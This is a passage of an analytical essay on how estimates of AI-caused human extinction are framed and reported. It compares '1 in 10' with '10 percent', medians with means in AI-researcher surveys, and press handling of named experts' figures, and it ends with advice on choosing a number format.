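Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so estimates of extinction from that cause should be no higher than those in the first row. But their mean was 3.2 points higher, a gap that would rarely arise by luck (p is about 0.007, calculated from the published averages). Presumably the question about control made experts think of a particular danger. So wording can change experts' estimates of extinction, although these two questions used the same number format and differed only in how they described the event.

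AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general question doubled to 10 percent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The preference for round numbers probably explains the difference. If many people answer either 5 or 10 percent, the median jumps from 5 to 10 once half of all respondents answer at least 10. In 2024, 51 percent of respondents did so, with all three versions combined. A headline saying the risk had gone "from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10" would report the medians correctly but exaggerate how far opinion had moved.

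A newer study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the general question and required a probability between 0 and 1. The median answer was 0.1, which appears in the title as a percentage. About 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The models were probably repeating published estimates, at least in part, so their median is not independent evidence that the risk is 10 percent.

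### Estimates from named people

Individuals express the chance in more varied ways. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his estimate in *The Precipice* (2020). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, gave his in a CBS interview in April 2025, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave his at an Axios event that September. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, posted his on X in September 2026. A Czech article about a series of video interviews, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports the estimates of Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

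| Person | Stated chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1 in 10 | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century |
| Hinton | 10 to 20 percent | AI taking control from humans |
| Amodei | 25 percent | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Hubinger | ">10%" | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Nanda | At least 10 percent | Human extinction |
| Irving | About half, like a coin toss | Human extinction |
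| Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" |

These estimates would not be comparable even if they were all converted to percentages, because they describe different outcomes over different periods. Ord's "existential catastrophe" includes futures in which people survive but humanity permanently loses its potential. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), "p(doom)", the informal name for such estimates, typically means the chance of extinction this century. Reporting that Ord sees "a 1 in 10 chance of human extinction" therefore changes his claim, even though it keeps his format.

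A warning about extinction can also leave out numbers. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes the statement in full. People who would give very different percentages can all sign such a statement, so readers can't infer from it whether the signatories had 1 percent or 50 percent in mind.

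### How the press reported ">10%"

Hubinger wrote in a post, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," but news reports gave his estimate in different ways. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept "more than". The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) left it out, though the article included it. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, gave 10 percent in both the headline and the summary. L'Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité*, from French-speaking Canada, also gave 10 percent but credited it to Jacob Coxon, a colleague of Hubinger's who had just resigned.

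Only the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) changed the number format, putting the odds at "better than one in ten".

Dropping "more than" turns a minimum into a best estimate. Someone who believes the chance is 40 percent can truthfully write ">10%", but a reader of the shortened version couldn't tell that the estimate was so high. The omission could understate the estimate by far more than the few points that a 1-in-X ratio might add to a reader's impression of the risk. SmarterArticles kept the minimum, using "better" to mean a higher chance of extinction.

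### Whether the effect carries over

No published experiment seems to have randomly given people either "a 10 percent chance" or "a 1 in 10 chance" of extinction from AI and compared their reactions. The nearest is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, which changed the answer format and added reference events at the same time. Grace and colleagues cite it as an extreme example of how the way a question is asked can change the answers. They suggest that AI researchers might be less susceptible to this effect because of their expertise and training in numbers. In their own survey, participants who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher estimates, so Grace and colleagues doubt that examples of other risks would make these participants give radically lower ones.

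Without a direct test, we can only judge whether the 1-in-X effect applies to an extinction estimate by how closely the estimate resembles the chances that psychologists have used in their studies. One difference is that extinction would kill everyone, so the effect should disappear if it comes from picturing one unlucky person.

A reader might still picture people, though, and take "1 in 10" to mean that AI will kill a tenth of humanity. With a world population of 8.3 billion, that would be 830 million deaths. A 10 percent chance that everyone dies has the same expected number of deaths, 0.1 × 8.3 billion, but the two are very different because losing a tenth of humanity would leave over 7 billion people alive. The confusion is plausible because forecasters discuss both kinds of event. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr describes a survey question about the chance that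 AI causes a disaster killing at least 10 percent of the world's population.

Extinction is also more severe than the outcomes in the experiments. A person who would be just as alarmed by a 5 percent chance of extinction as by a 15 percent chance has no reason to become more alarmed when 10 percent seems like 12. This applies more to worry than to perceived probability, because someone can be as frightened as possible and still judge one chance to be larger than another. In the 2018 experiments, the effect did not differ reliably between flu and Ebola, which is some evidence that a frightening outcome doesn't cancel it. But the two scenarios also differed in their stated chances, and the Ebola scenario put only the imaginary traveller's life at risk.

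Readers may also treat an extinction estimate as an opinion, unlike a hospital's figures, which come from counting patients. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Someone who agrees with her will probably dismiss "1 in 10" as readily as "10 percent". Other readers may already think the chance is higher than 10 percent. SmarterArticles cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53 percent of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Some of them might find a 10 percent chance reassuring in either format.

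On the other hand, "1 in 20" put people off even in the real-money lottery, which involved a single draw and no group of patients. The medians of 5 and 10 percent and Amodei's 25 percent are all within the range that researchers have tested with 1-in-X ratios, although they have compared those ratios with percentages only up to 20 percent. The wording is likely to matter most to people who see only a headline, because they have little information besides the number.

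The 1-in-X effect probably makes a chance of extinction seem larger and, less reliably, makes people more worried about it. If the effect is about as strong as in the lottery and slider experiments, "1 in 10" would seem like roughly 12 or 13 percent. This is an extrapolation, but researchers could easily test it. They could randomly assign people to "10 percent", "10 in 100" or "1 in 10", with the same event and period, and ask how large the chance seems and how much it worries them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two formats, they would need about 175 people per group, or about 390 for a difference of 0.2.

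### One survey result in several forms

The December 2024 survey shows what happens when a writer changes the format of a whole set of results. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles, the values that divide the answers into four equal groups. Adding the median and mean for the general question gives four figures to convert:

| Figure | Percentage | N in 100 | 1 in X |
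|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Median | 10% | 10 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Mean | 18.3% | About 18 in 100 | Between 1 in 6 and 1 in 5 |
| Upper quartile | 25% | 25 in 100 | 1 in 4 |

The mean has no good 1-in-X equivalent. "1 in 5" is 20 percent and "1 in 6" is 16.7 percent, so each is off by about 1.6 or 1.7 points. That error is nearly as large as the two points that the 1-in-X format added to people's estimates in 2018.

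The 1-in-X format also distorts how much researchers appear to disagree. From the lower quartile to the median, the chance rises by 9 percentage points and X falls by 90. From the median to the upper quartile, the chance rises by 15 points and X falls by only 6. A reader who compares the values of X will think that the cautious half of the researchers are spread far more widely than the worried half, but measured in percentage points, these quartiles show a wider spread in the worried half.

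The choice between the median and the mean matters more than either problem, because it changes the figure by more than 8 percentage points. Neither number is wrong. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. A writer who wants to convey what a typical researcher thinks should use the median and label it as the median.

A full version of the result might read: "In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 percent." Readers may think that researchers agree if "median" is left out, or that the whole 10 percent is for extinction if the second outcome is left out. The general question set no deadline, so adding "by 2100" would misstate it.

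### Half of researchers and at least 10 percent

Many reports give the share of researchers whose estimate was at or above some threshold, instead of the median estimate. Portfolio's summary, for example, says that half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French article on an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, says that more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10 percent or more.

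Each of these sentences contains two proportions. The first is a share of researchers, and the second is a chance that those researchers gave. If a writer puts both into the 1-in-X format, they become easy to confuse:

- Percentages: 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance.
- 1-in-X ratios: About 1 in 2 researchers gave at least a 1 in 10 chance.
- Mixed: About half of the researchers gave a chance of 10 percent or more.

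A hurried reader of the second version could think that 1 in 10 researchers expect extinction, or that the chance is 1 in 2. The third version is safer because the two numbers look different. Grace and colleagues wrote a particularly confusing sentence of this kind about another question in the 2023 survey, which asked whether very advanced AI would turn out well or badly. They reported that "one in ten participants" put at least a 25 percent chance on outcomes in the range of human extinction. Here "one in ten" is a share of people, but a reader who has just seen a 10 percent chance may take it for the risk.

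Such a sentence also tells readers less than it seems to. In the 2024 survey, 51 percent gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The lowest possible average consistent with those shares comes from assuming that everyone gave the smallest answer allowed:

0.26 × 25 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.49 × 0 = 9 percent

The highest comes from assuming that everyone gave the largest answer allowed, which is 100 percent for the top group and just under 25 and 10 percent for the others:

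0.26 × 100 + 0.25 × 25 + 0.49 × 10 ≈ 37 percent

The true average was 18.2 percent, but nobody could work that out from the two shares.

The exact threshold also matters, because many people answer exactly 10 percent, and they count toward "10% or higher" but not toward "greater than 10%". In one passage, Grace and colleagues wrote that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, estimated a "greater than 10%" chance, but in the caption of the accompanying chart they wrote "10% or higher". The caption is right, because if 51.4 percent had answered more than 10 percent, the median for that question would also have been more than 10 percent, and none of the three medians was. In the abstract of the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart wrote "at least a 10% chance".

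A writer can also use the threshold to describe one result in two ways that feel different. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the 2023 respondents predicted a probability of 5 percent or more, which makes 5 percent sound like a minimum. With a median of 5 percent, it would be just as true that half predicted 5 percent or less, which would make it sound like a maximum.

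### Ranges and minimums

Hinton's "10 to 20 percent" converts to "1 in 10 to 1 in 5". The second number in each ratio goes down as the chance goes up, so a writer who reorders the phrase as "1 in 5 to 1 in 10" puts the higher chance first. A reader who estimates the middle of the range by averaging 10 and 5 gets 1 in 7.5, or about 13.3 percent, which is lower than the actual midpoint of 15 percent (about 1 in 6.7).

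Wider ranges are harder to convert to 1-in-X ratios. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90 percent of answers to the general question ran from 0 to 70 percent, and neither end has a whole-number 1-in-X equivalent. Neither do the highest estimates in a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 researchers and other experts, where three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The median answer of the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed, 40–60 percent, would have to become "2 in 5 to 3 in 5". If the 1-in-X format makes a risk seem larger, an article that uses it only for low estimates will make only those estimates seem larger.

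A range also needs a label saying what it describes. Hinton's range describes one person's uncertainty, while "0 to 70 percent" describes disagreement among 1,321 people, many of whom may have been sure of their own answers. Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, which for AI gives roughly 3 to 30 percent, but people usually quote his exact-looking "1 in 10" without that warning.

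### Choosing a format

Most medical guidance opposes the 1-in-X format, although it is popular with family physicians. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner et al., 2021) advises against the format, as does Zikmund-Fisher.

The medical advice is based largely on patients' need to compare risks. Readers of a headline with a single extinction estimate don't have to compare anything, so this objection matters less there, but it matters again if the article mentions a second estimate or last year's figure.

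The simplest policy is to keep the source's format. Direct quotations require this, and it helps readers find the original. But when an article cites several people, mixed formats can mislead. If Ord's "1 in 10" appears next to the researchers' "10 percent", readers may think Ord is more worried, although the numbers are equal. A writer in that position does better to quote each person's words once and use one format for the comparison.

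Percentages are the obvious common format because most estimates already use them. They cover the whole scale and need no rounding, but they work badly for very small chances. Ord's table of risks also includes an asteroid or comet impact at 1 in 1,000,000, which is 0.0001 percent, and most readers will lose count of the zeros. The 1-in-X format is easier to read for such small chances, which may be why Ord chose it for a table that covers many orders of magnitude.

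Another option is to keep the second number fixed, as in "5 in 100" and "10 in 100", which makes risks easy to compare, as percentages do. This form also needs a noun, and "10 in 100 people" would be false. "In 10 of 100 equally likely futures" is accurate but strange, and it may suggest that somebody has counted the futures. If one of the risks is 1 in 1,000,000, a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI has to be written as "100,000 in 1,000,000", which is absurd.

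A writer could also print both, as in "10 percent (1 in 10)". People who see two formats tend to look for a consistent answer, so printing both might weaken the effect of either. But the experiments that suggest this compared formats in separate choices or ratings, and none tested a number followed by the same number in another format in brackets. Readers may remember only the more vivid format. Printing both also takes up space and makes a sentence that already has two proportions hard to read.

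An icon array is the most demanding choice, and it doesn't reliably remove the 1-in-X effect either. In the research that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, adding one had little reliable effect on perceived probability. In the lottery experiments that used a picture, the format still affected choices.

The human figures common in medical leaflets would make a 10% chance of extinction look like 90 survivors out of 100. A grid of 100 small globes, 10 of them coloured, would instead show 100 possible futures, with extinction in 10 of them. Every estimate in the article should use a grid of the same size, because a grid of 10 with one coloured globe reproduces the contrast between "1 in 10" and "10 in 100". Nobody seems to have tested whether readers understand such a picture.

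Percentages are the best default for most articles about AI, except in quotations, which should keep the original wording. This holds whether or not the 1-in-X effect applies to extinction, because the 1-in-X format also has problems with ranges, high estimates and rounding.

### Choosing the more worrying format on purpose

Someone who believes that the public is too relaxed about AI might choose "1 in 10" because it alarms people more. That choice can be defended, since both formats are true, no format is known to be neutral, and the writer has to use something. Nanda calls a chance of at least 10 percent absurdly high. If readers skim past "10 percent" as an ordinary statistic, the more alarming format could bring their reaction closer to what the risk warrants. Pighin and colleagues made a similar suggestion about doctors in 2011.

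Advocates writing about AI differ from doctors in ways that weaken the comparison. A doctor is supposed to act in the patient's interest, usually knows the risk from data, and can discuss the patient's wishes. An advocate addresses strangers who disagree about both the risk and what to do about it. How much people should worry is part of that dispute, so the advocate's own answer can't justify steering readers.

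Everyone else would be equally free to choose the format that helps their case. A company that wanted to calm people could write "a 90 percent chance that AI will not cause extinction", which is equally true. If each side does this, readers learn more about the writer's aims than about the estimate, and those who notice may trust all such numbers less.

Researchers can check whether a format conveys the chance that the forecaster meant, but not whether it brings readers closer to the true chance of extinction, which nobody knows. In 2018, slider answers were too high on average with both ratio formats, and higher with "1 in X". If the same happens with extinction, a forecaster who means 10 percent but writes "1 in 10" would lead readers to think the forecast is higher. A writer who thinks 10 percent is too low should argue openly for a higher number.

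Advocates may not need the extra alarm that "1 in 10" causes. In Growiec and Prettner's economic model, even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety because extinction would be so bad. If that is right, the case for spending doesn't depend on whether the wording makes a 10 percent risk seem like 12 percent, and a writer can explain directly how bad extinction would be.

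A writer still has to choose a format, and can do so fairly by choosing before seeing the numbers. A news organisation could use one format for all estimates between 1 and 99 percent, whether the forecast is hopeful or frightening. If it writes "1 in 10" for the chance that AI causes extinction, it should also write "1 in 10" for a 10 percent chance that AI cures a disease. An editor who is uncomfortable writing "1 in 10" for the cure probably chose it for extinction because of its effect on readers.
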